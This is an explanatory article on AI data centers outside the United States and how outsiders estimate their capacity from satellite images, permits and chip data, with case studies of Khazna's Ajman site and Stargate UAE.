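# AI data centers outside the United States and how their capacity is measured

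## What is counted, and who keeps the count

An AI data center is a site that houses, powers and cools chips specialized for training and running AI models. Most of the largest are in the United States, but companies and governments have also built or started large ones in the Gulf, China, Southeast Asia and Europe. Outsiders find it harder to determine the size of the sites abroad. Local authorities in the United States typically put building and air-quality permits online. Elsewhere the rules vary, and sometimes the only evidence is the owner's announcements and satellite images. The announcements also use different units, which can't be converted into one another without further information. One developer gives megawatts, another gives a number of chips, and a government gives "exaflops" or a sum of money.

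Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute, keeps the best-known public dataset of these sites. It defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other that share a chip owner or facility operator and run AI hardware, meaning GPUs (the graphics processors that Nvidia and others sell) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. There is no hard limit on the distance between buildings, but the rule of thumb is less than 10 km. The buildings do not need to share a network. A single hall and a campus of eight buildings therefore each count as one entry, which affects any claim that a site is the largest.

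### Why size matters

The computing used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2025 explainer, *What you need to know about AI data centers*. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The explainer puts the planned speed of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, at more than 250 times the combined speed of those A100s.

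Chips working on the same training run constantly exchange data, so engineers pack them tightly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to chillers or cooling towers outside the building. This outdoor equipment is the main feature that identifies an AI data center in a satellite image.

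Running trained models for users takes many chips too, but their location matters much less. Epoch AI gives the example of a data center in Texas serving a user in Tokyo. The signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel between them, while the model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A data center in Malaysia can therefore serve customers on other continents. Electricity supply is a tighter limit than distance. Epoch AI expected US AI data centers to need up to 30 gigawatts (GW) by late 2027, which would equal about 2.5% of average power generation in China, but 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

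A site's size is only a guide to what a developer could train there. An operator may divide one site among several customers and jobs. A developer can also link several campuses into one training cluster, although Epoch AI still called this uncommon in June 2026.

### Megawatts

IT power is the electrical capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment, in megawatts (MW). Facility power is IT power plus the power needed for cooling, power conversion, lighting and other overheads. Facility power divided by IT power gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Operators more often publish the ordinary PUE, which is the energy a site used over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment used. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE should be somewhat higher, because cooling needs more power on the hottest days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default peak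 PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else when no better evidence exists.

A colocation operator owns a building and leases space and power to the owners of the chips. If it announces a "100 MW" AI data center, that figure could mean either IT power or facility power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a site with 100 MW of IT power needs 100 × 1.4 = 140 MW of facility power, while a site with 100 MW of facility power has only 100 / 1.4 ≈ 71 MW for its servers. The first site can run 40% more chips than the second.

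Real sites also have separate figures for IT power and facility power. For March 24, 2026, Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power at Abilene.

Epoch AI estimates that these sites' average power consumption is typically 60–80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. The hypothetical site with 140 MW of facility power would then draw between 84 and 112 MW on average, so a utility that reported its average load might well report "100 MW" too.

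### Computing speed

Power alone does not determine how much computing a site can do, because some chips do more per watt than others. The direct measure is operations per second, and the usual unit for large sites is the exaflop/s, a billion billion operations per second. The figure depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number (64, 32, 16 or 8). Chips run faster at lower precision, and Nvidia's AI chips run roughly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Exaflop/s figures therefore cannot be compared unless the number format is stated. For example, the comparison of Abilene with GPT-4's cluster uses the A100's speed at 16 bits, but the speed it gives for Abilene matches the site's 8-bit figure. At equal precision, the ratio would be about half as large.

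To put different chips on one scale, Epoch AI converts each site's peak 8-bit speed into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits. Abilene's speed in March 2026 was 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 504 exaflop/s at 8 bits, and

5.04 × 10²⁰ / 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 254,700 H100e.

Nvidia's data sheets normally list a speed that applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the calculation. This is twice the speed the chip reaches otherwise, so Epoch AI halves it. A developer who uses the data sheet figure unchanged doubles the site's stated computing capacity.

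At Abilene's ratio of about 1,236 H100e per megawatt of IT power, "100 MW" equals roughly 124,000 H100e on one reading and 88,000 on the other.

H100e measures theoretical peak performance, and it suits training better than running models, which memory and the links between chips often limit. Two sites with the same H100e may therefore differ considerably in how many users they can serve. Epoch AI introduced a separate index for running models in November 2026. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of publications.

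### From announcement to operation

A capacity figure also needs a date and a stage. An announced site has a name, a planned capacity and perhaps a contract. At a site under construction, crews have started work. A structurally complete building has its walls and roof but may still lack chillers, transformers or chips. During commissioning, engineers test the equipment and bring servers up in batches. A site is operational only once it runs AI workloads.

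Buildings at a single site can be at different stages of construction and operation. In its March 2026 entry for Abilene, Epoch AI counted two buildings as operational. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2, which suggested that they were still ramping up. Building 5 had light construction activity, and Building 6 had no chillers yet. By November the site's IT power had risen from 206 to 824 MW, so a figure from eight months earlier would have been too low by a factor of four.

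Projected completion dates also change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the post that launched the dataset, forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be fully operational by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projected completion in the second quarter of 2028, with 2,263 MW of IT power.

It also matters who produced the number. A self-reported figure comes from the owner, developer, operator or sponsoring government. For a satellite-derived estimate, an outsider infers capacity from cooling equipment, buildings and other features visible from above. The owner knows what is inside the building but may have reasons to round up, or to quote the final phase as if it were already built. The outsider has no such interest but works with wide margins. Epoch AI reports that its estimates of IT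 power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Mistaking facility power for IT power at a site with a peak PUE of 1.4 introduces an error as large as that margin.

### The largest US sites

In late November 2026, the same five US sites led Epoch AI's rankings by both power and computing speed. The last column shows the ratio of the two estimates.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
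|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,236 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing speed, because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips there, which do fewer 8-bit operations per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. The ranking of foreign sites against American ones can also change depending on whether they are compared by power or by computing speed.

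The ranking can also change within a month. Earlier in November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100 equivalents, behind New Carlisle in power, and had DayOne Nusajaya, a Malaysian site, in fifth place. Estimates change in steps, when a researcher examines a new image or document. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart of the same data, fills the gaps with straight lines and warns that satellite passes in June and November leave August unknown.

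### Epoch's dataset

The dataset went public on November 4, 2025, as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. It covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with a total of about 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that this was roughly 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The headline measure was then facility power, but the current rankings use IT power, so megawatt figures in articles from late 2025 are not directly comparable with those in a table from late 2026.

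Epoch AI later added sites outside the United States, and by June 2026 its list included entries in China, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Portugal. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that the list passed 60 sites in July and covered about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 86 sites and 44% as of September 16. In late November the dataset had 99 sites, and Epoch AI estimated their combined capacity at 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of facility power.

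Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covered 46% of world AI computing as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The estimate compares capacity at the listed sites with an estimate of all AI chips sold, and much of the interval's width comes from uncertainty in that total. The dataset's estimated share rose from 27% to 44% between July and September, far too fast for construction alone. Most of the rise must come from researchers adding sites that already existed, so growth in the dataset's totals is a poor measure of growth in world capacity.

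Epoch AI's entry rules explain much of what is missing. It mostly includes sites that became operational in 2024 or later, and it includes planned sites only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely. In practice, this limits coverage of future capacity to the next two or three years. The size threshold is roughly 100 MW of IT power at full buildout. Epoch AI uses a lower threshold outside the United States to make coverage more balanced, but does not specify it.

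The count excludes any campus that a government has announced but nobody has begun to build, even a multi-gigawatt one. The numbers of foreign and American entries are not comparable, because a site too small to be included in Texas might be included in Norway. A site missing from the count may still exist. Only three of the 86 sites in September were Chinese, which Globaia attributes to what open sources can verify rather than to where companies are building. Epoch AI acknowledged in June that it may have missed a large facility outside the United States because it prioritizes American sites. The 46% figure is a world average, and coverage of any one country could be far higher or lower.

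Even when a building is well documented, its chip owner or user may be unknown. The dataset records the chip owner and the user separately, and neither is necessarily the company that runs the facility. Where colocation operators run the largest campuses, the operator may own none of the chips. In a November version with 96 sites, Epoch AI named a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, marking each name as confident, likely or speculative.

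### Other records

Commercial directories and trackers cover many more buildings, most of them without AI chips. They sometimes provide the first lead on a site, as when Epoch AI learned of Google's Goodnight site in Texas from Aterio. SynMax, which sells a satellite-based tracker, also flies drones with thermal cameras over sites and has changed the listed status of projects when the heat readings contradicted it. Synergy Research, JLL and Uptime Institute follow the data center market as a whole, and Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, compiled their 2026 findings.

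SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells subscribers a model of individual sites and draws the boundaries differently from Epoch AI. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a ranking topped by Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, each made up of several campuses. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus cluster exceeds 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW serves AI. Epoch AI has separate entries for Google's sites in Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs, so none of them ranks near the top of its list.

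Epoch AI's older list, which began in 2025 as *AI Supercomputers* and is now called GPU clusters, has over 500 entries and goes back before 2024. It draws mainly on company statements and press reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the list, estimated that it covered 10–20% of existing capacity. *AI Supercomputers* (2025) omits the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications, so nobody can match them to a location. The list was last updated in March 2026.

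Public programs such as EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing venture, publish specifications for the machines they pay for, often in more detail than a private owner would. National governments announce capacities for the projects they sponsor, and some publish national totals, often without a list of sites that outsiders could check.

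## How capacity is estimated from images, permits and chip data

Epoch AI's researchers first find a data center, then collect images and documents about it, and finally use models to estimate its power capacity in megawatts, its number of chips and its cost. They developed the method largely on US sites, and some steps rely on records that many other countries do not put online.

### Finding a site

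Most leads on data centers come from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. Epoch AI's researchers also sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while searching for part of Meta's Prometheus site in an Ohio business park. When a source names only a city or county, the researchers search the area in Google Earth and in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, by spotting a large patch of freshly cleared land. Because Amazon repeats its designs, they could identify the buildings there by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

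Researchers disagree about whether images alone are enough to find a site. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, based on a single test in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that even very large data centers may look too generic for an analyst to find without a lead. Both could be right, because a classifier that recognizes known data centers could still mistake many warehouses for data centers when searching a whole country.

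### Reading the image

Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers have many small ones (24 on each unit at Abilene).
- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, form rows of narrow rectangular units along the building. They have no fans, but their exhaust stacks are sometimes visible.
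- **A substation** connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top.

If a building of similar size has only trucks and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse.

An analyst needs pixels of about 50 cm to identify these features, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Epoch AI prefers 30 cm or finer for counting fans. New images this sharp cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Sentinel-2's free images have pixels 10 meters wide, too coarse to show a chiller, but the satellite passes often enough to date land clearing and roof completion. Researchers can therefore follow construction with free images and buy a few sharp ones to count equipment. For Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI listed five high-resolution images, the latest from May 13, 2026.

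Builders usually clear the site, lay the foundations, put up the steel frame, add the roof and then the cladding, install cooling equipment and substations, and finally commission the facility. Clearing is the easiest step to see. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 data to measure plant cover and found a detectable break in plant cover from construction at 19 sites. This signal would be weak in a desert. Sharp images of the foundations can also show the planned rack layout, which the roof later hides from above.

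The start of operation is much harder to date, because little changes outside when the servers switch on. At a Google site, Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats visible steam as clear evidence that two buildings were running. For another site, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an Epoch AI note concluding that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs were operational. Epoch AI based this on gas turbines that looked connected, with little construction around them, and on an earlier post by Elon Musk about the site. The inference is reasonable, but the number of chips came from the owner.

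Thermal images can help show whether a data center is operating. SatVu, a company that sells them, released one with 3.5-meter resolution showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so heat is evidence that machines are running but not that they are running AI.

### Permits and company documents

Permits can describe buildings before they are built. Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because diesel generators pollute when they run. The application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the facility owner's name. Gas turbines need a permit too. Epoch AI also uses tax agreements, grid operators' announcements of new loads and company reports. For example, the developer Crusoe gave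 the power capacity and number of GPUs for the Abilene data center in its 2024 impact report.

Adding up the capacity of a site's backup generators gives a first estimate of its size, since operators often install enough to carry the peak load. This sum can be far too low for the largest AI data centers, which increasingly have much less backup. The estimate covers facility power, which includes cooling as well as servers, because the generators must run both. Industry datasets also commonly use facility power, according to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026).

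Permits record what a company may build, which can differ from what it does build. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, but aerial photographs showed 35 there by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 showed 12, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An estimate based only on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines on the site in April.

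Utility records can also help analysts estimate capacity from images. In Memphis, the local utility published a map of two substations serving Colossus, one of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Images later showed a third substation about the same size as the second, whose published capacity suggested that the third would add another 150 MW. The utility's own announcement gave the same figure.

### From cooling equipment to megawatts

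Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, so the cooling equipment must be able to remove about as much power as the servers draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space of the unit. The output is the amount of heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas then give the site's power:

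IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. Cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

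144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this comparison only checks cooling capacity. Estimating IT power also requires an assumption about overhead. Epoch AI's default peak PUE for Google is 1.2, which puts the overhead factor between 1 and 1.2, so 210.5 MW of cooling implies IT power between about 175 and 210 MW.

### From megawatts to chips, and back

Sometimes the owner has disclosed the type and number of chips. The calculation then starts from the servers:

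IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes a share of the processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the site's other IT equipment. Epoch AI considers estimates based on chip counts more reliable than those from the cooling model, but chip counts are harder to get.

For most sites the calculation runs the other way, from IT power to the number of chips:

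Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead is the power of the whole server divided by the power of its AI chips alone. When Epoch AI has no separate figures for a server, it uses a combined factor of 1.74 for the two overheads, which it takes from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72-GPU rack. A last formula converts chips into H100e:

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

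Take a site with 100 MW of IT power whose chips each draw 1.2 kW and perform 5 petaflop/s (5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) at 8 bits. Then

100,000 kW / (1.2 kW × 1.74) ≈ 47,900 chips, and

47,900 × 5 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 121,000 H100e.

The chip values here are round assumptions for a recent Nvidia GPU, but they are consistent with real hardware. A server overhead of 1.74 / 1.14 ≈ 1.53 implies that a rack of 72 chips draws about 132 kW, in line with the rack power of over 100 kW mentioned earlier. The result of 1,210 H100e per megawatt is also close to Abilene's 1,236. If the 5 petaflop/s were a data sheet figure that assumes the chip can skip zeros, the site would have only about 60,500 H100e.

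Product names can cause another twofold error. A GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who say something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

Images cannot show which chips a data center contains, so Epoch AI infers them from a separate dataset of chip ownership, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. For a Google site operational in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs. For a Microsoft site operational by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes B200s. This method risks circular reasoning because Epoch AI derived xAI's chip holdings, and partly Amazon's, from its own analysis of their data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership data that is independent of that analysis.

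Epoch AI estimates each site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works. It uses the same rate for every site, whatever the hardware or local wages, so a cost figure in the dataset is not independent evidence of the site's size.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. For other sites, Epoch AI had only an indirect reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The model's estimates for those sites ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference. The maximum error was higher before Epoch AI tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model normally does better on data used to tune it than on new cases, so this range probably understates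 the error at a new site.

A further analysis produced the wider margin given earlier, a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would lie between 71 and 140 MW in about four cases out of five. The cooling model's error could in theory be larger. According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operator settings, such as fan speed, that are not visible from above. At Colossus, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published expected capacity was 300 MW.

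Combining several kinds of evidence narrows the range of estimates. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Researchers can't cross-check estimates this way when a site has only one or two sources.

Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, which remove heat more efficiently. The researchers noticed the mistake because their model returned an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same mistake had produced a plausible number, they might have published it, and the stated margins would not have covered the error.

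The model does not work at all for some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans on the outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power, but for now, estimating the capacity of such a building requires other evidence.

### What weakens outside the United States

The lack of permits affects forecasts most. Analysts can still estimate the capacity of a finished building from images of its chillers, but if a developer has announced eight buildings and started two, there may be no document to check the other six against. Disclosure also varies within the United States, where state and local laws do not make all construction information public, as 404 Media points out.

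Substations are also harder to assess. In China, they are often inside a rectangular building, with only the cables visible. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, operators may put them indoors to control the temperature, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An analyst can then confirm that the site has a grid connection but cannot estimate its capacity by comparing transformers, as was possible in Memphis. The shape and arrangement of chillers also vary between countries and companies, which raises the risk of a mistake like the one at Fairwater. In rainy regions, clouds can hide a site for long periods.

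Epoch AI's default peak PUE depends on the type of company rather than the climate, so a value that suits a temperate site may underestimate facility power at a hotter site in the Gulf. IT power does not depend on PUE, so it is the safer figure for comparing countries.

Chip data is often the weakest part of a capacity estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it could attribute 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Chip owners' rental arrangements with AI companies are often secret, including in the United States.

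A wrong guess about the chips makes the computing estimate wrong even when the power figure is right. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the dataset, records a revision of Huawei's Horinger campus in China on November 6, 2026. Projected power rose from 346 to 351 MW, but projected computing speed fell by 16%, from 168,000 to 141,000 H100e, as Epoch AI revised the mix of Huawei chips it expected there. The entry's current figures are 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, or about 476 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, the 100 MW site in the example above would have 48,000 H100e instead of 121,000. For a site where the chips could be either Chinese or American, uncertainty about the chips is larger than the usual error in the power estimate.

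### Heim and Pilz's objection

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to determine power consumption or the number and type of chips from an image.

The Federation's report acknowledges that satellites cannot see GPUs or anything else indoors, but argues that their images still let outsiders verify construction independently and make broad estimates of capacity. It uses images to test company announcements about a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's dataset and so was not a disinterested party, but evidence published since 2024 supports a good part of the argument.

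Heim and Pilz are still right that images do not reveal chip type. Epoch AI gets this information from company statements and ownership data, so any error in those sources carries over into its chip counts. The cooling model usually estimates power capacity within a useful margin, but an image of a chiller does not show how hard it is working or how many racks inside are full. A newly finished building may use only a small part of its capacity.

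Some researchers want to use satellites to enforce treaties on AI, but a government might hide a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, on the grounds that hidden sites would be difficult to detect. Declared sites are easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) rates satellite and aerial surveillance as less precise than inspection on the ground but able to detect major discrepancies between declared and actual infrastructure.

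Most of the commercial campuses abroad belong to this easier case, since their developers want publicity. Cooling equipment limits how much IT power such a site can run, because servers overheat without it. Suppose a developer announces that 1 GW of IT power is operational, but an analyst who has correctly identified the cooling equipment estimates that it can support only 200 MW. Even if the true cooling capacity were twice the estimate, the site could run no more than 400 MW. If the analyst instead finds enough cooling for 1 GW, the developer's claim is possible, but half the servers could still be missing.

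## Ajman and Stargate UAE in the United Arab Emirates

The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna Data Centers' announcements about a 100 MW AI data center in the emirate of Ajman with satellite images from 18 months of construction. Khazna, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, is also building Stargate UAE, a far larger project for OpenAI near Abu Dhabi. Outsiders have measured very little at Stargate UAE, so Khazna's record at Ajman is one of the better guides to how reliable the project's announced dates are.

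### Khazna's plan for Ajman

Khazna announced the Ajman site in October 2024. Its chief executive, Alnaqbi (2025), wrote in *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* that the facility would cover 100,000 square meters and have 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna had already broken ground, expected to finish in 15 months, and planned to have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025. The two timelines conflict if the 15 months began with the announcement, since they would end in January 2026. They are consistent if Khazna was counting from between April and June 2024, or if it planned to open some halls before finishing the others.

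Khazna did not specify whether the 5 MW per hall was IT power or facility power. S&P Global (2025) describes it as IT capacity, and Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* gives the total as 100 MW of IT capacity. At Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 140 MW of facility power. Khazna said Etihad Water and Electricity would supply most of the electricity, but did not give the size of the grid connection.

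### What the images showed

The Federation of American Scientists used eight free images, six sharp Airbus images from Google Earth and two coarser Sentinel-2 images. It could not choose the dates, and no image covers the four and a half months between mid-November 2024 and early April 2025. The table lists the images alongside Khazna's two announcements.

| Date | Source | What it showed, or what Khazna announced |
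|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Airbus | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| October 14, 2024 | Sentinel-2 | The outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground |
| Mid-October 2024 | Khazna | Ground broken; operational by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | Airbus | The dark line was the beginning of a paved road |
| April 3, 2025 | Airbus | Foundations incomplete, with bare ground in the east |
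| April 21, 2025 | Khazna | Steel structures complete; initial phase due in December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Airbus | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark foundation layer |
| August 22, 2025 | Airbus | Metal framework nearly complete, but foundations still exposed at the eastern end |
| November 13, 2025 | Sentinel-2 | Significant progress on the roof |

Khazna's claim to have broken ground was accurate, but "broken ground" has no exact meaning. Satellite images showed a perimeter and part of a road.

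Khazna was probably wrong to describe the steel structures as "now complete" in its release, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *Khazna Expands Infrastructure to Accelerate UAE’s Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The Federation's study bases its objection mainly on the April 3 image, which shows unfinished foundations. Later images are better evidence, because that one was taken 18 days before the release. They show that large parts of the building were still at the foundation stage five weeks after the release, and that the framework still had a gap at the eastern end after four months. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", possibly parts that were not yet visible at the site. If it did not, the announcement came at least four months early.

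In the same release, Khazna moved its target completion date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, a delay of about 15 months. The new date is much more realistic. According to the Federation, most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Counting from October 2024, that puts completion between April 2026 and April 2027, with Khazna's revised date near the middle. The original schedule allowed less than a year from the announcement. The Federation suggests that companies may focus more on marketing at the start of a project and correct their estimates as it proceeds. Khazna's estimate did improve, but one site is weak evidence for a general rule.

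The project has nearly met its revised date. On December 9, 2026, MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that Khazna was preparing to hand over the 100 MW facility. Khazna is a wholesale provider, so a handover presumably means that a customer takes over the halls, but it does not establish that servers are running there.

### What stayed undetermined at Ajman

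The Federation's study checked Khazna's dates but not its capacity figure. In the last sharp image, from August 2025, the building still lacked part of its frame, so there was no finished cooling plant to count. The November image was too coarse to show a cooling plant. The 100 MW capacity is therefore still self-reported, and the images give no information about the chips or who owns or uses them.

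Khazna also did not specify how much of the 100 MW belonged to the "initial project phase" due in December 2026. Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project* lists Phase I as 30 MW. If this is right, Khazna's 2025 release committed it to less than a third of the site by that date, and the full 100 MW may have been delayed by more than 15 months. The profile comes from a market research vendor, and neither Khazna's release nor the satellite study confirms the 30 MW figure. MEED's report from December 2026 refers to the whole 100 MW.

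Khazna has also publicized a Tier III certificate for Ajman, an industry grade for how well a data center can keep running during maintenance. The certificate described in the company's statement, which Mid-East.Info also carried, is for the design, so it does not show how much Khazna has built.

### Stargate UAE: 200 MW, 1 GW or 5 GW

Reports about Stargate UAE use three capacities that differ by a factor of 25.

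| What the figure covers | Stated capacity | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 200 MW | Complete and entering commissioning, according to Khazna |
| Stargate UAE, the whole cluster | 1 GW | Khazna was mobilizing for the next phase |
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | Mostly planned, with a revision under discussion |

The two larger figures date from May 15, 2025, when the presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5 GW campus of 10 square miles that G42 would build and operate with several US companies. It also announced the start of work on a 1 GW data center on the campus, which became Stargate UAE. G42's partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

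Much of the confusion comes from different uses of "first phase". In the Department's announcement, Phase 1 appears to be the 1 GW data center. Reuters also used the term for the whole 1 GW cluster in a September 2026 story, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, which backs G42, used it for the 200 MW. A headline that the "first phase" is complete could therefore refer to 20% or 4% of the campus.

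The claim that the project is the largest AI campus outside the United States also depends on the 5 GW figure. At 200 MW, the first two buildings would have about a quarter of the IT power that Epoch AI estimated for Abilene in late November 2026. They would be far smaller than the Malaysian site that ranked fifth in the world earlier that month.

The Department did not specify whether its gigawatts were IT power or facility power. Epoch AI records the 1 GW and the 200 MW as IT power. Khazna's latest statement supports this reading, since Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* summarizes it as 200 MW of "computing capacity". If the 200 MW were facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave about 143 MW for the servers.

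### From the third quarter to December

The Department announced in mid-May 2025 that work was beginning. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing for the two buildings to June 9. The clearing could have started somewhat earlier, because satellite images are often days or weeks apart.

In an October 2025 update from G42, a spokesperson confirmed that construction was progressing toward delivery of the first 200 MW in 2026 (TechNode Global, *G42 Provides Update on Construction of Stargate UAE AI Infrastructure Cluster*). Varghese wrote in *New update on Stargate UAE* that the cluster's full timeline was still unconfirmed, but Kamel (2025) wrote in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that G42 had said in October it expected to finish the full buildout in three years, or around October 2028.

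Kamel's article also reports the most specific promise. Al Mubarak told a conference on December 5, 2025 that the 200 MW would be "in place and ready" during the third quarter of 2026. He showed a time-lapse video and said that builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete and that over 5,000 workers were on site. These figures are evidence of a large, active building site, but they cannot be converted into megawatts.

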